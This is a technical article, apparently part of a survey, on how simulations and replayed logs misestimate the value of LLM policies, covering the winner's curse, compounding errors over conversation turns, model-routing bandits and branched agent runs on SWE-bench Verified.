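Giving each problem its own coin fixes this if there are enough marks to estimate each coin's bias. With only one stored answer per problem, a lookup returns the same mark on all five tries and predicts 50%. That is 20 points below the true 70%, while the single shared coin, fitted to the same record, is 27 points above it. With 20 marks per problem, drawing five at random with replacement predicts about 69%, and drawing without replacement removes the remaining error on average. These results apply only to retries that resend the original prompt.

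### The best of several noisy averages

Suppose the developer tries ten instructions on one problem, generating 20 answers with each, and every instruction has a true success rate of 60%. Each measured success rate has a standard error of √(0.24/20), or about 11 points. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured rate will average about 60 + 1.54 × 11, or 77%. (The exact binomial calculation gives 76%.) If she generates another 20 answers with the instruction that scored highest, she should expect 60% of them to succeed.

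This effect is known as the *winner's curse*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates that do differ. Let s be the standard deviation of the true success rates and e the standard error of each measured one. When the errors are independent, the part of the winner's apparent lead over the average that is real is, in expectation,

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

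If the ten instructions' true success rates have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points, h² is 25/(25 + 120), or 0.17. The instruction with the highest measured success rate will then appear to succeed 78.5% of the time, but its true rate will be about 63%.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 other questions, depending on the task and model. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Published prompt optimisers had the same problem. One of them, GEPA, rewrites instructions based on their failures. When it selected instructions using 16 questions from a task of sorting banking queries,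 its validation score rose by 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2 points, give or take 1.7.

### Why training makes the errors worse

Averaging reduces the error when a developer uses a simulation only to score a policy chosen in advance. Suppose all three instructions succeed 60% of the time on each of the 200 problems, and the developer has a coin for each cell. If she scores the policy "always reason step by step", the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel, and her estimate averages 60%, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

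Now suppose she trains a policy on the same coins. On each problem it will choose the instruction with the highest recorded average, and the best of three such averages is 69% in expectation. Every chosen cell errs in the same direction, so averaging over 200 problems makes the false gain of 9 points look precise without reducing it. The false gain is larger when a policy can tailor its choices more finely. A policy that had to use one instruction for all 200 problems would gain less than a point from luck, because each of its three options would be averaged over 4,000 marks.

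The same happens with behaviours missing from the recorded responses. If the model refuses 1% of the time for every problem and instruction, nearly every problem will have at least one instruction with no recorded refusal. A policy rewarded for avoiding refusals will pick those instructions, so refusals will almost disappear in the simulation while the real rate stays at 1%.

More generations per cell would shrink both errors. Errors that come from the form of the simulation don't shrink in this way. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, separate the predicted value of a policy π into two parts:

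predicted value = true value + E[R(x, π(x))]

where R(x, a) is the predicted outcome minus the true one. R can average zero over the recorded actions and still be large over the actions the policy chooses, because training favours high predictions and a positive error makes a prediction higher.

They give an example in which the simulation is very accurate but picks a bad action. An action is a number t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to a peak of 1 at, say, t = 0.99, then drops to 0 at t = 1. For a language model, t might be the share of the context window that the policy fills with worked examples, which leaves no room for an answer at t = 1. The simulation is a straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data on randomly chosen values of t. The fitted line has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of 0.003, so its typical error is about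 0.06. The best action according to the line is t = 1, with a predicted outcome of 0.995, but the true outcome there is 0. Splitting the data doesn't help, since either half produces the same line.

A more flexible simulation can fail too. In Bastani and colleagues' second example, nearly every recorded case received the same action, and the outcome depends only on the case. Applied to the maths problems, x is how easy a problem is, one standard deviation of ease adds b to the score, and the instruction makes no difference. A regression that lets the effect of ease vary by instruction can't separate, from this record, the effect of ease itself from the effect of ease combined with the common instruction. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits b equally between the two. The fitted model then wrongly predicts that hard problems lose fewer points under the rare instruction.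 A policy that gives hard problems the rare instruction therefore has a predicted gain of b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b, but a true gain of zero. If b is 15 points, the predicted gain is 3 points, and this error recurs in nearly every new sample.

Besides these constructed cases, Bastani and colleagues simulated a realistic one, the placement of refugees in 43 American locations. They designed the data so that no placement rule could beat random assignment. The usual procedure is to predict employment with a fitted model, optimise the placements, and then score them with predictions. In the simulation, it gave estimated gains of about 60%. The researchers found the same procedure in 53 of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, and 35 of those used the same model to choose the policy and to score it. The gains reported in such papers could still be real, and one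 of the groups whose refugee work Bastani and colleagues criticised has since established gains by a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes.

A language model used as the simulation can overestimate the value of a whole style of conversation. Wang and colleagues describe a policy that proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A real user would reject the edit, but a language model prompted to play the user may accept it with a compliment. Training then rewards confident proposals whether or not they are good.

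### How errors grow over turns

In a conversation, a wrong response also changes what comes afterwards. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error for a fixed policy π over H turns. They measure the difference between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each possibility. Let δ_t be this difference between the real and simulated next responses at turn t, averaged over the conversations the policy has with the real system. Let Δ_t be the difference between the real and simulated distributions of whole conversations up to that turn. The derivation goes as follows:

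1. Both conversations start in the same way, so Δ₀ = 0.
2. Imagine that the simulation supplies the next response in the real conversations. The result differs from the fully real conversations by δ_t. It differs from the fully simulated ones by at most Δ_t, because applying the same random step to two distributions can't move them further apart. Hence Δ_{t+1} ≤ Δ_t + δ_t.
3. Repeating this from the first turn gives Δ_t ≤ δ₀ + … + δ_{t−1}.
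4. If no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value, the expected rewards at turn t differ by at most R_max(Δ_t + δ_t).

When these limits are added up over all turns, an error at turn i counts at that turn and at every later one, which makes H − i times in total:

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) δ_i, for i from 0 to H − 1

J is the expected total reward. If δ_i = 0.02 at every turn and R_max = 1, the limit is 0.02 × (2 + 1) = 0.06 for two turns and 0.02 × 55 = 1.10 for ten, about eighteen times as high.

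An error of 0.02 can easily arise. A simulation that omits a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses has this error, because it is 1 percentage point too low on that behaviour and 1 point too high on the others combined. Suppose each turn earns a reward of 1 until the behaviour occurs and nothing from then on. Over ten turns, the simulation predicts a total reward of 10, but the real expected total is 9.47. The gap of 0.53 is about half of the limit, mainly because the formula also covers negative rewards.

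The formula is too loose for long conversations. Over 100 turns it gives a limit of 101 points, or about 50 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, whereas omitting the 1% behaviour produces an error of only 37 points. In the additive argument, another 1% of conversations go wrong at every turn, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) instead track the overlap between the two distributions. If the error after every possible history is at most δ, the overlap after t turns is at least (1 − δ/2)ᵗ, which can't fall below zero. Their limit is the best possible because a world with one good state and one bad state, much like the example of the 1% behaviour, reaches it exactly.

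The bound on the gap also depends on the type of reward. If only the final answer is scored, from 0 to 1, the gap is at most half the sum of the δ_i. This bound grows in proportion to the number of turns and is 0.10 over ten turns.

All of these are upper bounds for a given error, and a real simulation may do much better. For example, a simulation that words every answer differently from the real model has a δ_i close to 2, the maximum, but it may still predict perfectly which answers are correct. So a developer can't infer the score error from how closely the simulation's text matches the real model's.

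The value of δ_i also depends on which policy she measures it under, because it is an average over that policy's conversations with the real system. A small value for the behaviour policy therefore doesn't guarantee a small value for the trained policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a version of the result with two terms, one for the simulation's error on the recorded data and one for how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. The survey gives the quadratic growth as the reason some methods limit simulated runs to fewer than ten steps.

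The same recursion applies to training on recorded histories, with δ_i replaced by ε_i, the average difference at turn i between the new policy's choice of action and the recorded policy's. The difference in return between the two policies is then at most R_max times the sum of (H − i)ε_i.

### From a wrong score to a worse policy

A simulation can misjudge every policy and still pick the right one, for example if it is 10 points too high on all of them. To limit the damage from a wrong choice, let δ, now without a subscript, be the largest difference between the real and simulated value of any policy under consideration. Suppose training finds a policy π̂ whose simulated value is within ε of the best available. If π* is the policy that is really best, then

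J_real(π*) ≤ J_sim(π*) + δ ≤ J_sim(π̂) + ε + δ ≤ J_real(π̂) + ε + 2δ

The first and last steps each add at most δ to the shortfall, because the simulation can underrate the best policy and overrate the chosen one. The trained policy therefore falls short of the best by at most ε + 2δ. Suppose policy A succeeds 70% of the time and policy B 60%, but the simulation estimates 65% for both. Each estimate is off by 5 points, so a developer who picks B gets a success rate 10 points below A's.

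The weak point is that δ is defined as the largest error over all policies. Comparing simulated and real scores for a handful of policies gives a typical error, and training may well end at an atypical policy. Wang, at Tencent, proves the result for a controller and the model that responds to it, and states that the experiments estimate neither ε nor δ. Lobel and Parr get the same factor of two when they combine this argument with their limit. If only the final mark counts, there are ten turns, and δ_i is at most 0.02 for every policy, then δ is at most 0.10 and the loss is at most 20 points plus ε.

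### Remedies and their limits

The most direct check on a chosen action is to generate new responses to it. Another 20 answers to the winning instruction are free of selection bias, though their average has a standard error of 11 points. Hu and Tang tried this on their self-rewriting loops by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions not used in selection. The check took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop and removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical gain. The questions also no longer provide an independent check once the developer uses the results to choose another policy.

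Held-out data help less if she uses them to fit a second simulation, because it can repeat the errors of the first, as the straight-line example shows. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this by scoring the policy on reweighted outcomes held out from optimisation. This again requires coverage and known probabilities.

A fairer score does not necessarily lead to a better policy. Hu and Tang tested a rule that picked the best rewrite on half of the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, this rule's final instructions were 1.6 points worse (standard error 1.2) than those from the simple rule.

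*Shrinkage* pulls each estimate towards the average. For the ten instructions with a true spread of 5 points, multiplying the winner's lead of 18.5 points over the average by 0.17 lowers its estimate from 78.5% to the correct 63%. If every instruction has the same number of marks, shrinkage keeps their order but gives the developer a more realistic idea of whether switching is worthwhile. She has to estimate the true spread and assume that the errors are independent. In Hu and Tang's loops, where all candidates in a round shared part of their error, shrinkage removed most of the overstatement on average but left errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points in particular settings. Ridge regression is also a form of shrinkage, and it caused the bias in Bastani and colleagues' second example.

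*Pessimism* means subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate, so that the policy maximises a cautious estimate. Suppose one instruction has 14 correct answers out of 20 and another has 264 out of 400. Their averages are 70% and 66%, but after subtracting two standard errors they are about 50% and 61%, so the policy picks the second. Bastani and colleagues list several methods that maximise such a lower bound. When all actions have 20 marks, the penalty is nearly the same for each, so it hardly affects the choice. The penalty also covers only the uncertainty that the developer can calculate. Under the simple formula, an instruction with 20 correct answers out of 20 has an estimated standard error of zero, and so does the straight line fitted to unlimited data. A cautious policy will also avoid good actions if the record has little data on them.

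The developer can also keep the policy close to what she has sampled, either by forbidding other actions or by penalising distance from the behaviour policy. At Tencent, Wang confined the controller's three settings to ranges that looked safe in real calls. Outside those ranges, for instance, a more elaborate prompt style had multiplied token use more than twentyfold. The ranges were too tight for programming tasks. In a replay of past sessions, the restricted controller allowed too little tool use in 64% of the cases where such tasks needed tools. An added rule cut this to 1%, and the estimated token savings fell from 47% to 35%. Even if the policy is restricted to familiar actions, a sequence of them can lead to a conversation history that nobody recorded. With free text, nearly every message is new, so the developer has to decide what counts as close to the sampled messages.

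Fresh live calls supply information that the other remedies lack, about the actions that the policy has come to prefer. The developer can pause training, send some of the current policy's prompts to the responding model, compare the results with the simulation's predictions and refit the simulation. In the straight-line example, a single call at t = 1 would expose the problem. For the instruction that looks like 77% and is really 60%, 100 calls would show a gap of about three and a half standard errors. The refitted simulation will have errors elsewhere, and further training will move the policy towards them, so the developer has to repeat the check as the policy changes. Even 100 fresh calls with one prompt have a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses.

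## Experiments on single choices: routing and prompt selection

A developer doesn't need to fit a simulation if her policy makes only one choice per input and she has a full-outcome table. Researchers who study model routing often have such a table.

### Turning a benchmark into an online test

To build a routing benchmark, researchers send each query in a collection to every model, mark the answers and record what each one cost. They store the results in a table with a row for each query and a column for each model. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tests a router on three such tables. RouterBench has about 35,000 queries, and GPT-4 marked each answer right or wrong. SPROUT has about 44,000 queries and more than a dozen models, and a Llama model marked the answers. Open LLM Leaderboard v2 covers 18 models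 and marks answers by whether they exactly match a key.

The reward is y − ρc, limited to the range from 0 to 1, where y is the mark, c is the cost and ρ sets how much cost matters. On RouterBench, the most accurate model is a GPT-4 version from late 2023, whose answers cost about a third of a cent on average. At ρ = 100, a correct answer at that price is worth 0.68, while a correct answer from GPT-3.5 at its average price is worth 0.98. A wrong answer is worth zero whatever its cost, because the reward can't go negative.

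The simulated online test hides the outcomes of the models that the learner doesn't choose. It works as follows:

1. The program takes the next query from a shuffled list and shows it to the learner as a list of numbers that summarises the text.
2. The learner picks a model.
3. The program looks up that model's mark and cost, and tells the learner only the resulting reward.
4. The learner updates its estimates before the next query.
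5. The program, which has the whole row, calculates the *regret*, meaning how much more the best choice would have earned.

Unlike the matching method for partial logs, this procedure never discards a query, because the outcome of every choice is known. The researchers can also calculate regret, which they couldn't do from a partial log or a live service that gets only one answer per query.

The regret is hard to interpret when the table has only one answer per model and query. A learner's average reward plus its average regret equals the average reward of the "best choice". On Open LLM Leaderboard v2, with low values of ρ, this sum is 0.93, although no single model answers more than 56% of the questions correctly. Regret is evidently measured against a chooser that already knows which of the 18 models answered each question correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky, which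 no router could predict.

It is more useful to compare a learner with the same learner when it sees every outcome. Sridhar and colleagues make this comparison for LinUCB, a standard method that predicts each model's reward as a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the query, then picks the model with the highest optimistic estimate. On Open LLM Leaderboard v2, LinUCB scores 0.56 when it sees every outcome and 0.49 when it sees only the outcomes of its own choices. Hiding the other outcomes therefore lowers its score by about 0.08, and most of the remaining gap to 0.93 has another cause.

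### Predicting the outcomes of unchosen models

The researchers' own method is meant to recover some of the hidden information. Models with similar training tend to succeed and fail on the same queries, so one model's result is evidence about the others. After the router receives the chosen model's score, a small neural network predicts how much better or worse the other models would have done. The router then learns from the real reward and a selection of these predictions.

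One version of the router pools real and predicted rewards in a single model. A second version, which the researchers call decoupled, keeps a separate learner that uses only real rewards and gradually shifts weight to whichever of the two does better. For a linear learner, they prove that the expected regret of the decoupled version grows no faster than the smaller of

√(dKT log(T/d)) and √(dKT log(T/d)/(m + 1)) + ε√(K²T/(m + 1))

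apart from logarithmic factors. K is the number of models, T the number of queries, d the length of the list describing each query, m the number of predicted rewards per query and ε a limit on their random error. The first expression is the usual rate for learning from real rewards alone. In the second, four accurate predictions per query would cut the main term by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but large errors would cancel the benefit.

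These are the average rewards of the linear learners when ρ is at most 300:

| Learner | Outcomes seen per query | Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | RouterBench | SPROUT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | None used | 0.382 | 0.451 | 0.587 |
| LinUCB | One | 0.488 | 0.628 | 0.758 |
| Thompson sampling | One | 0.502 | 0.651 | 0.763 |
| Decoupled router | One, plus predictions | 0.533 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
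| LinUCB, nothing hidden | All | 0.563 | 0.684 | 0.796 |

Thompson sampling, another standard method, keeps a probability distribution over how good each option might be, draws one value for each option and picks the option with the highest value. The decoupled router beats both standard methods on all three benchmarks. It closes 60% of the gap between LinUCB with hidden outcomes and LinUCB with revealed outcomes on Open LLM Leaderboard v2, 85% on RouterBench and 36% on SPROUT. Averaged over all values of ρ, the better of its linear and neural forms beats the strongest competing online method by 7.0%, 2.3% and 0.8% respectively.

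These gains depend on information that a partial log can't supply. The network learns to predict the difference between two models' marks on the same query, so it must train on queries that both models answered. The results therefore apply best to a developer who already has a full table on similar queries and wants to keep learning from a service that shows her one outcome at a time. They are much less informative for a developer who starts with only a log.

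The theory also explains the results less well than the rewards suggest. According to the formula, more predictions should help as long as they are accurate enough. But in the main experiments, the router kept a prediction only when the predicted difference from the chosen model was unusually large. When the researchers used predictions for every unchosen model on RouterBench, the reward fell from 0.675 to 0.643, below that of plain Thompson sampling. Their proof also assumes that the predictions for each model are off by a fixed amount plus random noise. In their check, a regression on the query text predicted the errors 5% to 13% better than a fixed amount did, so the errors partly depend on the query.

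The decoupled router still performed well when the researchers deliberately corrupted its predictions. They lowered the predicted rewards of the better half of the models, raised those of the worse half and added noise. With low ρ on RouterBench, the worst corruption raised the router's regret from 0.214 to 0.246, still below the 0.261 of LinUCB, which doesn't use the predictions. The pooled version's regret rose from 0.254 to 0.276, which is higher than LinUCB's.

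Another check replaced the text encoder, the program that turns queries into numbers. For ρ of 800 or more on RouterBench, this lowered LinUCB's reward from 0.508 to 0.356 and the linear decoupled router's from 0.547 to 0.398. Both drops were far larger than any difference between the competing learners. At intermediate values of ρ, two competing methods scored slightly higher than the decoupled router, so a developer who uses a different text encoder can't count on the same ranking.

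The reported confidence intervals are narrow, about ±0.001 for the decoupled router's score of 0.675 on RouterBench. They come from ten trials with the data in different orders, so they measure how much the score varies with the data order and the learner's random choices. Every trial reuses the same stored answers. Asking the models again or drawing new queries would have made the rewards vary more.

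### Real messages and simulated readers

Brooks and colleagues tested algorithms that choose a prompt for messages encouraging people to walk more. Such messages need a reader as well as a language model, so the researchers recorded the model's output and simulated the reader's responses.

They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to generate 1,000 messages for each pair of prompt and context. A context combines one of four bands for the user's step count on the previous day with one of three locations, giving 12 contexts. Most experiments used five prompts, each asking for a particular tone, such as mildly optimistic or mildly pessimistic. That makes 60 pairs and 60,000 stored messages.

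In each round, the program draws a context, lets the algorithm pick a prompt and takes a random message from the matching 1,000. It scores the message's style and puts the scores into a formula for the reader's response, which is the square root of the number of steps the next day. It then adds random noise. The ingredients have quite different origins:

| Ingredient | Origin |
| --- | --- |
| The messages | Llama 3.1, recorded beforehand |
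| Their style scores | Models trained on 22,000 other Llama messages for each style |
| The effect of style on steps | A model fitted to the 2023 Intern Health Study, which followed medical interns |
| The noise in the steps, in the main runs | Random numbers with a spread set by the researchers |
| The contexts | Uniform random draws, unaffected by earlier messages |

Replaying the stored messages reproduces the language model's part very accurately, because 1,000 draws per pair closely represent what the model writes. The stored messages also let the researchers calculate the true average reward of each prompt, which would have been difficult with a live model. However, no intern received any of the messages. The researchers note that no deployed system of this kind yet used a language model to write messages in real time, so they had no real reactions to record.

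The algorithms they compared differ in what they learn from each round. Ordinary Thompson sampling learns a separate average reward for each prompt, or for each of the 60 pairs if it takes context into account. The researchers' method learns how the style of the delivered message affects the reward, so a message from one prompt also helps it judge the others. Its *partially online* form estimates beforehand which styles each prompt tends to produce, while its *fully online* form learns this during use.

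In a simple test where only optimism affected the reward, both forms had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, and the partially online form did especially well. As the number of prompts grew, its regret stayed about the same, while the fully online form's regret rose noticeably. About 50 advance generations per pair, far fewer than the 1,000 in the store, gave most of the benefit, which is useful for a developer with a small budget. However, stored messages replace the language model throughout the test, so the model can't change between the advance estimate and its use.

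In these tests, the algorithm had the important advantage of measuring the right styles and assuming the right form of relationship between style and reward, except when the researchers were testing the effect of a mistake. When they made it track a style only weakly related to optimism, it sometimes did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling. A developer with real users wouldn't know which features of a message matter, so she couldn't tell beforehand which of these results would apply.

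The noise matters even more for practical use. In the main runs, the researchers set the random variation in the reader's response equal to the variation caused by the messages. When they raised it towards the level estimated from the health study, every algorithm did worse and the differences between them shrank. In a test with 40 prompts and high noise, the algorithms were apparently still learning after 10,000 rounds. At one message a day, 10,000 rounds would take 27 years with one user, or ten days with a thousand users if they all react in the same way.

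The comparison therefore gives good evidence about how fast each algorithm learns when readers behave as the fitted formula predicts, but none that any prompt makes people walk more, because the formula assumes that effect.

### Choosing how to present a skill

A single choice can also come before a long task. Agents built on language models often receive written *skills*, which are reusable instructions for jobs such as fixing software or searching a house. In *SKILLALIGN*, Ren, Kang and Zhang (2026) studied how to present them. They ran the agent on the same task with the same skills presented as the full text, a short hint, a compressed summary or an ordered workflow, and also with no skill text.

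One of the benchmarks is ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks with 140 test episodes. When a search selected five relevant skills from a library of 1,000, the MiniMax model succeeded in 75.0% of episodes with hints, 73.6% with the full text, 69.3% with summaries and 64.3% with workflows. Without any skills, it succeeded in 50.7%. Hints led to only two more successes than the full text, but they took about 80 tokens and the full text took about 4,700. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 89.3% of episodes without skills, and its results with the four presentations ranged only from 91.4% to 94.3%.

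These were real agent runs, and they form a full-outcome table with tasks as rows and presentations as columns. Ren and colleagues also used recorded outcomes to train a policy that picks a presentation for each task. They scored every outcome as the reward minus penalties for long skill texts and long runs, then trained a small Qwen model to predict the best-scoring presentation. They generated additional training outcomes in another simulated environment, ScienceWorld.

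They accurately call their test of this policy on ALFWorld a "replay-based policy-learning analysis". Looking up the recorded outcome is valid here, even though the agent takes many steps, because the policy acts only once, before the task begins. The recorded success or failure already reflects everything the agent did afterwards. If the policy could change the presentation halfway through, the rest of the recorded run would no longer apply, as happens when a router switches models mid-task.

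They conclude that the choice of presentation "contains learnable signal but remains far from oracle selection", where the oracle always picks the presentation with the best recorded outcome. The winner's curse inflates that oracle's score. Suppose all five options succeed 70% of the time on every task, and the table records one independent run of each option per task. The oracle would then succeed on 99.8% of tasks, although every policy would succeed on 70%. Repeating each run would show how much of the oracle's advantage is real. The best fixed presentation is a safer comparison, since luck inflates its score much less.

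### What the marks leave out

A router that scores well on a table of marks may still disappoint users, who may prefer a shorter or friendlier answer to one that a judge rates higher, care about price and delay, or ask different questions from those in the benchmark. These are limits of the recorded data, and researchers can record more. RouterBench and SPROUT already include costs, and Sridhar and colleagues give a version of the reward that also subtracts a penalty for delay. To capture preferences, a developer can show users several models' answers to the same query and store their ratings alongside the marks.

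She can correct for a different mix of queries without collecting new responses, as long as she knows the mix and the table covers each type. Suppose model A answers 80% of maths queries and 60% of programming queries correctly, while model B answers 70% and 75%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, B scores 72.5% and A scores 70%. In a service where 80% of queries are about maths, A scores 76% and B scores 71%. The correction assumes that the maths queries in the table resemble the ones users ask, which is doubtful if the benchmark consists of exam questions and users want help checking invoices.

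Some gaps remain because users react to the service. If a new router improves the answers to programming queries, users may send more of these queries, or harder ones. The old record doesn't include that change. Ratings also go out of date as users get used to better answers.

### An offline start with continued learning

A router can start with estimates from recorded data and then update them in use. OrcaRouter does this, as does the decoupled router, which starts with pretrained predictions. For both, the reported results with only one visible outcome per query come from replay.

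The routing experiments give some support for continuing to learn after offline training. On RouterBench, CARROT, a router trained on recorded outcomes and then frozen, earned 0.646 at low values of ρ, compared with 0.675 for the decoupled router. The gap was much wider at high values, where CARROT earned 0.396 and the decoupled router earned 0.547. But the two routers also differ in how they process queries and predict rewards, and when ρ is 1,000, an error of a hundredth of a cent in the predicted cost changes the predicted reward by 0.1. To isolate the benefit of continued learning, researchers would have to freeze one copy of a router after offline training and let an identical copy keep learning on the same queries.

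If the queries, models and scoring stayed the same, a live run of that comparison should agree with the replay apart from chance. A developer learns more from a live trial when those conditions change. The benchmark gives the learner a score right after every choice, whereas in a service scores may arrive late or not at all. If 2% of users rated their answers, 35,000 queries would give the router 700 scores to learn from, and the people who rate answers may not be typical. A replay can imitate the missing scores by hiding 98% of them at random, but the developer would need real users to find out which 2% respond.

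## Experiments that branch live runs from recorded ones

When a router changes models partway through a task, the record doesn't contain the rest of the new run, but a branching rollout can supply it. Gonuguntla used about 900 live runs to measure how far such branches depart from the record and to test whether their outcomes could have been predicted from it.

### The protocol

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 software problems taken from real projects. An agent reads the code, types commands and eventually submits a patch, meaning a set of changes that should fix the problem. Two Qwen3 models took turns as the agent, a small one with 4 billion parameters and a large one with 14 billion. Each run had a limit of 50 steps. Both models ran at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token. Each experiment went as follows:

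1. One model, the base model, works on the task until it submits a patch or runs out of steps.
2. The program marks two branch points, at 30% and 70% of the run's length. In a 20-step run, these come after steps 6 and 14.
3. For each branch, it rebuilds the software environment as it stood at that point, checking that each repeated command succeeds or fails as it did the first time.
4. It loads the recorded message history, so the next model sees exactly what the base model saw.
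5. A model continues from there to the end. In the *swap* branch this is the other model, and in the *control* branch it is the base model again.

A swap branch can diverge from the recorded run because the model is different, because even the same model might have written something else on a second try, or because the rebuilt environment doesn't exactly match the original. The last two causes also affect the control branch, so the difference between the branches estimates the effect of changing the model. Without controls, Gonuguntla would have attributed all of the divergence to the swap.

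Gonuguntla ran six sets of 30 tasks, three starting with the small model and three with the large one. For each starting model, one set had tasks of all difficulties, one had easy tasks, and one had easy tasks with a reminder about the step limit. Each of the 180 base runs had up to four branches, and 717 branches in total could be scored. During rebuilding, 99.99% of the 11,702 repeated commands returned the same success or failure code as before.

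### How soon the record stopped applying

The edit distance is the number of commands one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the recorded continuation into the new one, divided by the length of the longer one. It is 0 if they match and 1 if they share no commands. Gonuguntla also measured how much of the recorded continuation came before the first difference, because after that point a lookup describes a situation the new run never reached.

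| Change of model | Branch point | Edit distance: control | Edit distance: swap | Record still valid: control | Record still valid: swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small to large | 30% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 0.49 | 0.75 | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small | 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 86% | 39% |

Swaps departed further from the record than controls did in all six sets and at both branch points. About three quarters of the early swaps differed at the first command, compared with 35% of the small model's early controls and 6% of the large model's. Late swaps kept more of the record, perhaps because the new model takes over work that is nearly finished.

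The large model gives stronger evidence against replay than the small one. Its early controls kept 74% of the record, while the swaps kept 8%. The small model's figure of 3% is lower, but its controls kept only 27%, so a lookup would have been wrong about most of its later steps even if the router had never switched.

Gonuguntla also concludes that switching up to the larger model changes a run sooner and more than switching down, but the controls make this doubtful. An edit distance can't exceed 1, so with early controls at 0.67, the swap could add at most 0.33. It added 82% of the possible increase, compared with 86% in the other direction. Most of the apparent difference could come from the small model's greater noise.

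These measures are also strict. Two agents that open the same file with slightly different commands count as having diverged, and every later step counts as invalid, even if both agents make the same repair. Finding out whether replay gives wrong answers requires comparing outcomes.

### Whether the record predicted the outcome

Each model had also attempted the tasks from the beginning on its own. Gonuguntla used these runs to imitate an evaluator that has only logs. When the router switches to the large model, for example, the evaluator looks up whether the large model solved that task alone and predicts the same result for the switch. An evaluator that works from logs has to assume something similar, though Gonuguntla doesn't claim that any published benchmark uses exactly this rule.

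The predictions for 356 swap branches came out like this:

| | Switch succeeded | Switch failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay predicted success | 0 | 2 |
| Replay predicted failure | 3 | 351 |

Agreement ranged from 97% to 100%, depending on the direction and branch point, and was 98.6% overall. But the base models solved only 0% to 3% of the tasks, so always predicting failure would have been right 99.2% of the time. Replay was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the result was a success, while always predicting failure would have been right in two of them.

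Five cases are very few, and they aren't independent. Two of the three successful switches were on the same task, from different branch points, and the lookup gave the same prediction for both. An evaluator that recognised half of all successes would miss all three of three independent ones one time in eight. The result therefore shows that replay failed here, but gives little idea of how often it would fail with agents that solve half of their tasks.

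In a separate comparison of each branch with its own base run, there were also five changes of outcome. Three were the successful switches. The other two came from one task that the large model had solved and the small model failed when it took over at either branch point. None of the 359 control branches changed the outcome. If swaps and controls were equally likely to change it, the chance of all five changes falling among the swaps would be about 1 in 32, or about 1 in 8 if each of the three tasks involved is counted only once.

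Replay also predicted the patches badly. The average similarity between the predicted patch and the real one was at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the similarity between a model's own base patch and its control patch was only 0.31 for the small model and 0.53 for the large one, so no evaluator could have come close to 1. Two different patches can also both be correct.

Gonuguntla describes the study as a controlled pilot. It used one agent program, one collection of tasks and two small models from the same family, both *quantised*, meaning their weights were stored with fewer bits to save memory. The step limit was also low. In the set with all difficulties, the large model ran out of steps without submitting a patch in 24 of 30 base runs, compared with 17 for the small one. With a higher step limit, switching up to the large model might have helped more often.

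The study shows that replay looks up situations that didn't occur, but it doesn't show that replay ranks routers in the wrong order, because it never compared a ranking from logs with one from live runs. Suppose router A really solves 50% of tasks and router B 40%, while replay estimates 35% and 30%. Both estimates are too low, but the developer still picks the better router. Replay is more likely to get the order wrong when one router switches early and often and the other rarely switches, since its errors will then differ between them. Gonuguntla names comparing the two rankings, with more capable agents, as the next step. The branched runs could also be used to test estimators that need less compute, including importance weighting, which breaks down over runs as long as 50 steps.

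### Why identical requests return different text

The small model's controls diverged from the record in 90% to 96% of branches, and the large model's in about half, even though both models ran at temperature 0, where one might expect the same request to always give the same answer.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces much of this variation to how servers group requests. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The same group would give the same result again, but a user can't control who else is using the server. Most of these differences have no effect. But when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference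 can change which one is chosen, and in an agent's run that token may be part of a command that determines the rest of the run. The number and type of processors can also change the answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) removes the effect of other users by sending one request at a time, and finds that reusing saved calculations can also change a model's responses. An agent sends its whole history to the model at every step, so servers usually save the intermediate calculations for the part they have already processed and reuse them. The experiment ran 80 tool-use tasks in ten configurations. With reuse switched off, a second run reproduced the first exactly, including the probability of each of 277,280 tokens. Between 36% and 91% of the runs with reuse differed from those without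 it.

This may matter especially for branching. The base run builds its history step by step and can reuse its saved calculations. A branch receives the same history all at once, so the server may calculate it differently. Gonuguntla's controls include the resulting noise but can't identify its source.

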